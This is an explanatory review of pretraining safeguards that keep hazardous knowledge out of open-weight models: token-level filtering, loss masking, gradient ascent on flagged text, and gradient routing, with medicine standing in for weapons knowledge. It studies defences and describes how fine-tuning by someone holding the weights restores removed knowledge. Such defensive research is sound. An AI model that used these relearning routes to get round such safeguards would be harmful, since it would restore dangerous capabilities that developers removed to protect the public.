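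On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the released version scored 81.0%, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the released version still outperformed its predecessor, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express. Filtering therefore reduced the gain in hacking ability between the two models but didn't eliminate it.

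Kimi K3, the model K3.1 Pro started from, already had considerable hacking ability, though it was well behind the frontier. In independent tests, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the UK AI Security Institute had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

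The filter's timing probably limited its effect. K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, so it starts with what that model learned about security in pretraining, and removing cyber material afterwards only prevents further training on it. The resistance to fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* came from filtering that began with the first token of pretraining, so there is no good reason to assume that K3.1 Pro is as resistant. Someone with the weights could fine-tune it on the kinds of tasks that Moonshot removed.

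Hacking is also harder to separate from useful ability than knowledge of pathogens is. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it, and a model can learn that skill from ordinary debugging. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. This shows that the released model programs well, but not how much programming ability the filter removed.

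The evidence for the reduction comes from Moonshot. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report, and that nobody outside the company could check the figures before the weights were available. Publishing the weights lets others test the 81.0%, but to check the size of the reduction they would also need the unfiltered version, which Moonshot has a good safety reason to keep private.

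## Is it better to remove single tokens than whole documents?

Removing single tokens works better than removing whole documents when the aim is to keep a model from learning one subject while it learns a neighbouring one, though the best evidence comes from small models and a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to remove medical knowledge and keep biology. They chose medicine because the models they could train were too weak to show a filter's effect on dangerous abilities. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

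A document filter has to keep or drop each page whole, but many pages mix medical and non-medical text. Rathi and Radford found no medical tokens in about 23% of documents. In 37%, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical, and the remaining 40% contained a smaller share. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in those were medical. Dropping the flagged documents therefore discards about as much non-medical text as medical text, and leaves medical sentences scattered through the rest of the corpus. A model can still learn from these sentences, just as GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in its English training documents.

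Researchers had already tried training on selected tokens, but to make pretraining more efficient. *Rho-1* (2024) applies the loss only to tokens that the model predicts much worse than a reference model trained on high-quality text does.

### Masking and removal in one sentence

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and went home", and a token classifier flags "inserted the catheter". The table shows how each method handles this example, where each box stands for a placeholder.

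| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, page flagged | Nothing | Nothing |
| Document filtering, page not flagged | The nurse inserted the catheter and went home | Every word |
| Loss masking | The nurse inserted the catheter and went home | "The nurse" and "and went home" |
| Token removal | The nurse □ □ □ and went home | "The nurse" and "and went home" |

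Only masking lets the model read about the catheter before it predicts "and went home", which matters when a developer wants to keep the model from learning about a subject. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* reports a second experiment, in which models trained on documents about invented entities learned to answer questions about them accurately while avoiding their names. The researchers meant this as a test case for copyrighted material, where a developer may want a model to discuss a work without copying it. The result is also a warning for developers trying to keep weapons knowledge out of a model, because a model can learn a good deal about things it has not learned to name.

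### How to label a token

People can label a document as medical fairly easily, but labelling millions of single tokens by hand is impractical. Rathi and Radford took their labels from the features of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that also supplied MANCELLE-3B's labels. Many of these features respond to a recognisable topic, such as pharmaceutical research. The labelling went as follows:

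1. Take a published sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Have one language model describe each feature and a second decide whether the description is medical. After the team discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.
2. Label a token as medical if at least two of these features respond to it unusually strongly, meaning at least four standard deviations above their average.
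3. Extend the label to a neighbouring token if any medical feature responds to it at all, and repeat until nothing changes.

The second step requires two features because a single general one, such as "references to health", also responds to words that are not really medical. The third step extends the labels from single words, such as "catheter", to whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter".

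Running a 9-billion-parameter model and its autoencoder over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so the team labelled a sample of 128,000 documents and used 8.2 million tokens from it to train a classifier that takes less compute to run. A classifier needs the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term. The team therefore trained two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and fitted a linear classifier to their combined activations.

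| Token classifier | F1, mostly academic papers | F1, web pages |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, 395 million parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| Two-way pair, 61 million parameters each | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Two-way pair, 224 million parameters each | 0.856 | 0.894 |

The pair of 61-million-parameter models beat an off-the-shelf model three times their combined size. Adding medical papers to the pair's training text and enlarging both models raised scores further. However, these F1 scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which are noisy. The document classifier scored higher, 0.941 on web pages, but against a different set of labels. Removing whole medical documents also discards the harmless half of each one, however accurately the classifier finds them.

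Training takes roughly three times as much compute per token as running a model of the same size, so scoring the corpus with the final classifier's two 224-million-parameter models would take about 8% as much compute as training the 1.8-billion-parameter model. For models above about 15 billion parameters, it would take less than 1% as much compute as training.

### How much medicine did the models lose?

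To compare the two approaches, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models using filtering thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured loss on medical and biology papers. For any given rise in medical loss, token filtering raised biology loss less than document filtering did.

They then measured how the effect changed with model size, using a quantity they call the compute slowdown. They first plotted the medical loss of unfiltered models against the compute used to train them. For each filtered model, they read off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss:

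slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss.

The appendix gives the inverse of this ratio, but the reported figures use the version above. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. Both methods became more effective as models grew.

The team trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 means that it does about as well as an unfiltered model with only about 22 million.

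That is smaller than any model in the main comparison. The largest model used about 890 times as much compute as the smallest, so the 7,000 figure seems to rely on extending the unfiltered curve beyond its last measured point. It is safer to conclude that the slowdown was more than 890-fold, because the filtered model predicted medical text worse than even the smallest unfiltered model did. That is still a far larger effect than document filtering had.

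Loss on medical text also makes token filtering look better than it is, because the filter acts on the same predictions that the loss measures. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this for masking. They also used their autoencoder labels to strip unrelated tokens from the test papers, so the test and the token filter share a definition of what is medical. A model trained with removal may never have seen some medical words before the test, so its high loss may partly reflect unfamiliar vocabulary that a little training would fix.

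Question-answering tests give more convincing evidence. After training on multiple-choice questions from other subjects, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on an entrance exam for Indian medical schools and on the American medical licensing exam. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on the American exam and the medical parts of MMLU. It slightly lowered biology scores, about as much as document filtering did, and had no visible effect on other subjects.

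The team also trained the models to chat and asked them health questions that people commonly search for. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was relevant, coherent and factually correct. The paper is inconsistent about how much token filtering worsened the answers. According to the text, they were four times less relevant and coherent and ten times less correct, but a figure caption gives factors of three and up to 20.

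The sample answers show that a filtered model may answer a question wrongly instead of declining it. Asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model described contaminated food. The model trained with masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one trained with removal described a disorder of cell division. The document-filtered model correctly connected botulism with food but listed the wrong causes. Confident false answers are a poor response to health questions, so a developer who filters a subject would also want the model to decline questions about it.

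### Resistance to fine-tuning

Rathi and Radford next simulated an attacker who has the model's weights. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's medical loss, using whichever learning rate reached that loss fastest. For comparison, they applied RMU to an ordinary model.

| Method, 1.8 billion parameters | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to RMU |
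|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

RMU began with a much higher medical loss than any of the filtered models, but most of that advantage disappeared within a few steps of training. O'Brien and colleagues found circuit-breaking similarly fragile in larger models.

Undoing token removal took about nine times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering, a much smaller advantage than the compute slowdowns suggest. The two measures are on different scales, but the contrast supports the suspicion that part of token removal's high medical loss is superficial. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining with every method. RMU weakened fastest as models grew, so filtering's lead over it widened even though filtering also became relatively easier to undo.

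*DETER*, an independent test, found a smaller advantage still for token removal. After token removal, models of 113 million to about a billion parameters needed only 1.26 to 2.16 times as many fine-tuning tokens to relearn the missing knowledge as they did after document filtering. Token removal also harmed performance on biology more. The document filter was set to catch nearly every medical document, which may explain much of the difference. A developer willing to discard a lot of harmless text can get some of the benefit of token removal from document filtering, which is simpler.

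### Wrong labels and looser thresholds

Any classifier for a real hazard will make some mistakes. To see how much they matter, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of their classifier's labels, filtered the data, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping a tenth of its decisions raises the error rate to about 19% rather than 21%, because a few of the flips correct existing mistakes.

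Filtering got much worse as the classifier made more errors, and the first few extra errors did the most harm. The team found that lowering the threshold can compensate. A lower threshold catches most of the medical tokens that a weak classifier would otherwise miss, and a large enough model can still learn biology from what remains.

However, looser thresholds made the models worse at everything, and losing biology text hurt the smaller models most. Randomly flipped labels also do less damage than many real classifier errors. A classifier that misses every document on one toxin leaves a coherent body of knowledge in the corpus, whereas the same number of random misses leaves fragments of many topics.

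Token classifiers were less affected by poor training labels than document classifiers were. In one experiment, Claude labelled whole documents or sentences, and each token inherited the label of the text around it. Filters built from these crude labels were only slightly less effective, though the gap widened with model size. In another experiment, a small classifier labelled the training data for a larger one. The larger token classifier outperformed its teacher, but the larger document classifier did worse than its own. Tolerance of poor labels matters for weapons knowledge, because an available autoencoder may have no features precise enough to mark it.

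Filtering is much less effective when it starts late. When the team began masking only after 40% of pretraining, the slowdown was about a tenth as large. This strengthens the doubts about Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer removed cyberattack material only after pretraining. Because most of filtering's effect comes from early in training, a developer who wants a separate version for vetted users could filter first and teach dual-use material to a copy of the model later, without retraining from scratch.

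### Teaching a model to refuse what it does not know

One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know a subject to recognise questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this with the chat versions of their 1.8-billion-parameter models. They fine-tuned each on health questions answered with a one-sentence refusal and on ordinary requests answered normally. A model that generalised correctly would refuse new health questions and answer everything else.

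The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. These results are averages over three fine-tuning runs.

The proposed explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so a health question contains words that a model trained with removal has hardly seen. But an insult can consist entirely of common words, which would explain why earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity.

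Linear probes could separate medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as models got larger. But probes on models trained with token filtering were much worse than probes on the unfiltered model at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The token-filtered models seem to represent medicine as an unfamiliar subject without distinguishing its branches. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but would struggle to make it refuse questions on one branch of medicine and answer questions on another.

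The order of the results is also consistent with this explanation. Only token removal keeps nearly all medical words out of the model's input. Masking leaves them in the input throughout training, and document filtering leaves them in the pages it keeps.

However, familiarity with medicine does not explain why the document-filtered model refused so many ordinary requests. It had seen some medicine, so it should have behaved more like the unfiltered model. In a second version of the experiment, the models learned to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence. The document-filtered model then seldom refused ordinary requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on medical ones. Its failure in the first version may therefore have had as much to do with learning to write refusals as with recognising medicine.

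The neurology probe is a weak test for two more reasons. Its models had 61 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as those in the refusal experiment. Also, a model that knows no medicine would confuse the branches of medicine regardless of why it refuses. A better test would leave a second, harmless subject, such as sailing, out of training and then ask the model about it. If unfamiliar words trigger the refusals, the model should refuse those questions too, which would be an annoying fault in practice. Rathi and Radford report no such test.

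The claim about toxicity has better support. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, further training on only the harmless sentences from toxic Reddit threads did not help a model recognise toxic comments. Training on the full threads with the toxic tokens masked helped more than ordinary training on the same threads, and did not make the model's own output more toxic. So masking may be better for toxic text, which the model should recognise, and removal for hazardous knowledge, which it should not learn.

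### Masking whatever looks surprising

Classifiers may miss private data, because a password or account number may not resemble anything they have learned to detect. *Surprise Masking*, by researchers at OpenAI, describes a method that needs no trained classifier. The trainer runs the text through a publicly available reference model, which should not have seen the private data, and computes the average loss over short windows of, for example, four tokens. If the average exceeds a threshold, the trainer masks the loss on that window. This masks random passwords, which have a very high loss, but keeps routine code, which is easy to predict.

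The team fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model on synthetic programming conversations containing 100 private values, each of which appeared in 100 conversations. An attacker then received roughly the first three quarters of each value and had 128 attempts to complete it. After ordinary training, the attacker approximately recovered 66% of the values. Masking tokens at the strictest threshold reduced this to 2%, while masking the same number at random did not help. In models pretrained on similar data, recovery fell from 97% to 2%. Using OpenAI's trained detector of personal data preserved the models' coding ability but did little to stop the leaks.

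Surprise is a crude signal, and masking more harmless tokens generally made the models less useful. On a benchmark of credentials hidden in code, the method reached an F1 of only 0.471, because any threshold low enough to catch most credentials also flagged too much ordinary code. These false positives would be a serious fault in a tool for cleaning a dataset before publication. They matter less in training, where some of the wrongly masked text is gibberish that a model learns little from predicting.

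The method is a poor fit for weapons knowledge. A reference model trained on published science would assign high probability to much of the dangerous material and low probability to plenty of harmless text.

### From medicine to weapons

Medicine is an easier target than most real hazards because it is a large subject with distinctive words, abundant text and ready-made exams. Weapons biology is much smaller and shares most of its vocabulary with harmless research, so a token classifier would probably make more mistakes on it. Rathi and Radford also trained the classifier to find medical knowledge, which is only a proxy for the text that makes a model capable. A passage on laboratory technique that never mentions a pathogen might still improve a model's ability to make one.

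The trend for filtering to work better in larger models may not continue either. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse if very capable models learn a subject from the few examples that slip through, or from material supplied in a prompt. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters, about four times as many as their largest model has. Such tests would also need to address how the text is labelled. The models that labelled the medical text were far more capable than the ones being trained, but a developer training the most capable model yet would have no stronger model to use.

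## Does it help to train the model against flagged text?

Training against flagged text does help, at least as a defence against fine-tuning and when added to filtering. In *DETER*, Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi took the most medical documents that a filter had discarded and used them as negative examples during pretraining. In their largest model, an attacker then needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning to restore the missing medical knowledge as after filtering alone. The result is surprising because the method, gradient ascent (reversing the sign of the training loss), has a poor record when developers apply it to finished models.

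### Gradient ascent after pretraining

In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Jang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make trained models forget passages they had memorised. When a 2.7-billion-parameter model forgot 32 passages of 200 tokens each, its average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. The accuracy of a 125-million-parameter model fell from 43.4% to 39.9%, and it became much worse at dialogue. Forgetting 128 passages at once substantially harmed models of every size, but forgetting them in four successive groups of 32 caused almost no harm.

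Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *Negative Preference Optimization* that when ascent continues for too long, the model's general ability quickly drops to zero and it starts to write gibberish. They attribute this collapse to ascent still pushing at full strength on text the model has already forgotten. Their alternative loss pushes less as a passage's probability falls below what it was under the original model, which delays the collapse.

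A second problem is that the text to forget resembles the text to keep. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) tested ascent on image classifiers, and most runs either changed almost nothing or broke the model. A classifier can recognise a cat photo it has never seen because it has learned from other cats, so raising its loss on that photo tends to damage its recognition of cats in general. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also concludes that ascent does not simply reverse the original training.

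Part of this criticism does not apply to hazardous knowledge. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues judge gradient ascent by how closely the resulting model matches one that never saw the deleted data, which is the right standard for a privacy request. But a developer worried about weapons may be happy with a model that is even worse at the subject than one that never saw the data, as long as it retains its knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

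### Alternating between learning and suppression

Glarou and Jaggi followed Rathi and Radford in trying to remove medicine and preserve biology. The procedure has five steps:

1. Rank the documents in FineWeb-Edu by how medical a classifier judges them to be.
2. Remove the highest-ranked documents until they account for 20% of the corpus's tokens.
3. Set aside the top 5% as negative examples.
4. Pretrain on the remaining 80% as usual.
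5. After every 50 ordinary steps, take one ascent step on a batch of negative examples.

The ascent steps use the current learning rate, which controls how far a step moves the weights, multiplied by a constant c. The value of c was 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest. The largest model trained on about 20 billion tokens, which works out to roughly 63,000 ordinary steps and 1,260 ascent steps.

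This adds about 2% to the compute. Unlearning methods usually also need a second loss that keeps the model close to its original predictions on harmless text. Here the 50 ordinary steps serve that purpose. When the team added such a loss to a related suppression method, each round took more than three times as much compute, and the model was no harder to fine-tune.

### Results at four model sizes

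The team applied RMU to the document-filtered models. To test resistance, the team repeated Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning attack, training each model on biomedical papers from PubMed until it predicted unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size did. The table gives the number of fine-tuning tokens each model needed, relative to document filtering alone.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with ascent |
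|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1 | 1.26 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 1 | 1.51 | 1.43 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 1 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 13.53 |
| 1,030 million | 1 | 2.16 | 1.47 | 20.36 |

Ascent during pretraining also outperformed ascent after pretraining by an equally large margin. The team applied ascent to the finished 521-million-parameter filtered model, using the same negative examples and a penalty for changing its predictions on other text. This raised the amount of fine-tuning needed by only about 5% and damaged general text prediction slightly more than ascent during pretraining did.

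The protection is slight in absolute terms. The largest model needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning with ascent and 0.10 million without it. At the average length of the papers in O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack, that is about 335 papers instead of about 16, and an attacker could easily download 335. The 2.09 million tokens are also only 0.010% of the number used in pretraining.

The ratio of 20 is imprecise too. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the filtered model caught up after two or three steps and the suppressed one after about 51. The ratio would be about 25 if the filtered model needed two steps and 17 if it needed three. The team repeated the fine-tuning with three orderings of the data but pretrained each model only once, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between pretraining runs.

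It is also unclear whether larger models make the suppression harder to undo, which matters most. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of tokens an attacker needed to undo it rose about fivefold, from 0.39 million to 2.09 million. The pretraining data grew ninefold, so the attacker needed somewhat fewer tokens relative to pretraining.

When the 521-million-parameter models matched the unfiltered model at predicting PubMed text, they were all still much worse at answering medical questions, and the one trained with ascent was worse than the one trained with document filtering alone. The team therefore continued the attack on the two largest models to 0.08% of pretraining, or 16 million tokens for the largest. At the end, the models trained with ascent still scored lower than the document-filtered ones on medical questions, and about the same as the models trained with token removal.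 Ascent's large lead over token removal therefore holds for text prediction and the early part of the attack, and may matter little against an attacker who keeps going.

### The cost to biology and general ability

Small models often score near chance on multiple-choice tests, so Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on the correct answer. The table shows how much the largest model's loss differed from an unfiltered model's before any fine-tuning.

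| Method | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token removal | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| Filtering with ascent | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

An increase of 0.59 means the typical probability of each token in a correct biology answer fell to exp(−0.59), or 55%, of its value in the unfiltered model. With filtering alone, it fell to 64%, so most of the damage to biology came from the filter. For medicine, the equivalent figure was 28% with filtering alone and under 2% with ascent. Token removal and RMU both harmed biology more than ascent did, and their effects were easier to undo.

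Ascent harmed biology performance more in smaller models. At 113 million parameters, it did about twice as much damage on biology questions as the filter did (+1.01 versus +0.49). On research text, that model's loss rose slightly more for biology abstracts than for medical papers. So the method does not reliably separate neighbouring subjects in very small models, and the case for it depends on the separation seen in larger ones.

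Up to a point, increasing c makes a model harder to fine-tune. Beyond that, the general loss rises and the attacker needs little extra training.

### Why the optimizer needs two memories

An optimizer is the algorithm that uses gradients to update the weights. Most optimizers also store information about past gradients, called their state. Part of this state is momentum, a decaying sum of earlier gradients. With a decay factor of 0.95, for example, a gradient contributes 95% as strongly to the next step as it did to its own, about 90% as strongly to the one after, and so on. These later contributions add up to 19 times the original one.

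If ascent and ordinary training share this memory, each ascent gradient keeps pushing the weights during the ordinary steps that follow, and momentum from ordinary training distorts the ascent steps. Glarou and Jaggi avoided this by keeping a separate state for each objective, so the objectives affect each other only through the weights. Compared with ordinary training, the second state increases memory use by about half with AdamW, a common optimizer, and by closer to a third with Muon, the newer optimizer used in the main experiments.

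A test at 113 million parameters, with weaker suppression than in the main experiments, shows what sharing does:

| Optimizer states | General text | Biology papers | Medical papers | Fine-tuning needed, relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | −0.02 | +0.57 | +0.47 | 1.66 |
| Shared | −0.01 | +25.60 | +10.99 | 1.62 |

Sharing severely damaged the model's predictions on biology papers but hardly changed its loss on general text, so a developer who checked only the general average would have missed the damage. Ordinary training probably kept repairing the predictions on general text because it used similar web pages, but it did less to repair those on academic biology.

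Before the attack, the shared version also appeared to suppress medicine far more successfully than the version with separate states. But nearly all of its extra loss on medical text disappeared within a few fine-tuning steps, and it took no more training to recover than the other version did. A very high loss on the target domain is therefore poor evidence of tamper resistance.

Keeping separate momentum is not enough with AdamW, which also tracks the typical size of past gradients and uses it to scale each step. When the team shared only that estimate between ascent and descent steps, general ability fell severely. A finding in *DualOptim* (Zhong, Luo and Liu, 2025) may explain why. When image classifiers were trained to unlearn examples, the gradients from examples to forget were much larger and more variable than those from examples to keep. An estimate built mainly from small gradients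 would make the occasional ascent step too large. Zhong and colleagues also proved that separate momentum lowers an upper bound on how much the weights vary, assuming the two kinds of gradient are almost uncorrelated.

### Starting later

Glarou and Jaggi also delayed ascent until 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, while filtering from the first token in every run. They spaced the ascent steps more closely in the delayed runs to keep the number of steps the same, and adjusted c to keep the general loss similar.

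Starting ascent at 60% of training made the models harder to fine-tune. At 521 million parameters, the attacker needed 16.0 times as many tokens as after filtering, compared with 13.5 times for ascent from the start. However, the late start also raised the loss on biology questions more, by 1.02 instead of 0.70. The closer spacing does not explain the extra resistance, because using that spacing from the beginning in the smallest model gave a ratio of only 2.77, compared with 3.67 for the late start.

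Filtering, by contrast, loses most of its effect if it starts late. A developer could therefore filter from the start and decide on ascent well into the run. But waiting until pretraining is over seems to be too late, given the 5% gain from ascent on a finished model. Starting at 60% probably works better because the model still has 40% of its ordinary training left, so it keeps improving at everything else while ascent keeps its performance on medicine low.

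### Other ways to suppress the text

Plain ascent also beat six alternatives at 113 million parameters, judged by how much fine-tuning each required for a given rise in general loss:

- Truncated ascent stops at the probability of a uniform guess.
- Local entropy pulls the 5,000 highest logits towards the average, which blurs the model's preferences.
- Maximum entropy pushes the whole prediction towards a uniform guess.
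- Uniform-target self-distillation lowers only the observed token to the probability of a uniform guess.
- Past-self distillation trains the model to predict medical text as its own early checkpoint did.
- Small-model distillation has it imitate a 61-million-parameter model.

Imitating a checkpoint from 5% of the way through training required 1.42 times as much fine-tuning as filtering did. Ascent required 1.8 to 2 times as much at a similar general loss. Ascent's advantage seemed to persist at 224 million parameters, where the team tested only the best alternatives.

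The proposed explanation is that ascent doesn't specify what the model should predict instead, while ordinary training on the other text teaches it useful predictions. This is plausible, but the experiment does not separate this effect from other differences between the losses. It also did not test unlikelihood, which Korbak and colleagues had tested in pretraining, so the results don't show whether unlikelihood or ascent would work better here.

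At 113 million parameters, ascent made an unfiltered model harder to fine-tune, but combining it with filtering made the model much more resistant for the same general loss. Without a filter, the ordinary training steps teach the medical knowledge that the ascent steps are meant to suppress. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that a larger model might have enough capacity to satisfy both objectives and keep the knowledge. They did not test ascent with token filtering, which would remove more of that conflict.

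Ascent on individual medical tokens worked slightly less well than ascent on whole documents. In the smallest model, two token-level versions reached ratios of 2.43 and 2.94, compared with 3.05 for whole documents, and only one reduced the relative damage to biology. About 71% of the tokens in the negative examples were medical, so there was less to gain from token-level labels than in filtering. Token-level labels might help more if a developer had to use documents only partly about the target domain.

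### When the classifier is wrong

False alarms matter more here than in filtering, because training against a harmless page, such as one on cattle disease, can also weaken what the model learns from similar pages.

Glarou and Jaggi therefore used two thresholds, one for filtering and one for choosing negative examples. The filter caught 99% of medical documents in the test set, but only 45% of the documents it removed were medical. The threshold for negative examples had 94% precision but missed about half of all medical documents. If they had used everything the filter removed as negative examples, more than half of those examples would have been harmless text.

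Medical pages that the filter misses are also missing from the negative examples, so ascent can counteract them only if suppression spreads beyond those examples. Some spreading does occur, since ascent on educational web pages also made the models worse at PubMed papers and medical exams. But a narrow set of negative examples could still leave the models' knowledge of whole branches of a subject intact.

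The team did not vary the classifier's quality, so it is unknown how quickly its mistakes would erase the benefit. For a real hazard, there may also be too little hazardous text to train against. The ascent steps use about 2% as many tokens as ordinary pretraining if the batches are the same size. In *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier at its standard threshold flagged only 0.94% of pretraining documents as hazardous. If those were of average length, a developer would have to use each one about twice or add documents that are less clearly hazardous.

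### Using secrets as negative examples

Gradient ascent exposes the model to the most dangerous documents, which filtering would remove. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) showed that a model can learn information from text it is trained against. In a specially designed setup, a 160-million-parameter model saw certain passwords only in examples that trained it not to produce them. It later guessed those passwords 13% more often than chance.

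Gradient ascent raised the 521-million-parameter model's loss on PubMed text by 11.1, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of about 66,000. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this is worse than uniform guessing, so the model has learned something about which tokens to avoid. It may just avoid medical words in general, or it may retain more specific knowledge that an attacker could extract.

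*DETER* does not settle this, because its only attack was fine-tuning on medical papers. The team tried no jailbreaks, did not supply medical facts in the prompt, and did not check whether harmless fine-tuning weakens the suppression. The last omission is important because fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit-breaking. Until someone runs such tests, a cautious developer could draw the negative examples from widely published material in the target domain, and filter out passwords, private records and the most sensitive technical details instead of training against them.

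## Can flagged material be confined to weights that are then deleted?

Flagged material can largely be confined to weights that are then deleted, at least in models of up to a few billion parameters. Training stores what the model learns from flagged text in a designated part of the network, which the developer can delete before release or keep for vetted users. The main advantage over filtering is that this works much better when the classifier misses some of the harmful text.

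### Choosing which weights learn

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the general method. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a mask m that depends on the example:

change in weight = −η × m × (gradient of the loss for that weight),

where η is the learning rate. For flagged text, m is 1 for the designated weights and 0 for the general ones. The model still uses all its weights to predict the text. This is the simplest version of the rule. Cloud and colleagues place their masks on the signals that flow backwards through the network, and also allow fractional or negative values.

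Suppose a model chooses between two words using one general weight g and one designated weight d. The word that appears in flagged text has a logit of g + d, and the other word's logit is fixed at 0. Both weights start at 0, so each word has a probability of 50%. Ordinary training on flagged text raises both weights equally. Once each reaches 1.5, the flagged word has a probability of 95%, and deleting d lowers it only to 82%. With routing, training on flagged text raises only d. Once d reaches 3, the probability is again 95%, but deleting d returns it to 50%.

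The team tested the method on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added neurons to some layers, routed selected tokens from the forest stories to those neurons, and deleted them after training. A little extra training on other stories repaired some of the damage. When the team labelled every forest story, the filtered model was the most resistant to relearning them. When they left some unlabelled, gradient routing removed more of what the model had learned from forest stories than filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 of them. However, routing also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to how much text the team routed.

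A test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters gave a less clean separation. The team routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology and by 1.94 on general web text. The team then briefly trained the model on web text to repair it, and on two biology documents to simulate an attack. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology and 0.03 higher on web text than before the deletion. An increase of 0.18 makes the typical biology token about 17% less likely, a modest effect after such a weak attack.

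### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, introduced a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It divides the training text into three groups:

| Training text | Weights that predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | All | Designated only |
| Confidently harmless | General only | General only |
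| Everything else | All | All |

The earlier version blocked the backward signal at the activations of general neurons. This distorted the updates to designated weights in earlier layers, because part of the signal never reached them. It also let the general neurons' outgoing weights learn from flagged text, because those weights received their gradients before the signal reached the block. Selective gradient masking instead computes every gradient as usual, then sets those of the general weights to zero just before the update.

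Switching off the designated weights on some harmless text prepares the model for their deletion. If they were always active, the general weights could come to depend on them, and deleting them would damage the model's other abilities. This may have happened in the virology test.

The main experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, 3.7% of which came from biology articles. In each layer, the team set aside for biology one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles from the training data, and a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

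The table gives each method's compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an unfiltered model could have reached the same loss with 38% less compute.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

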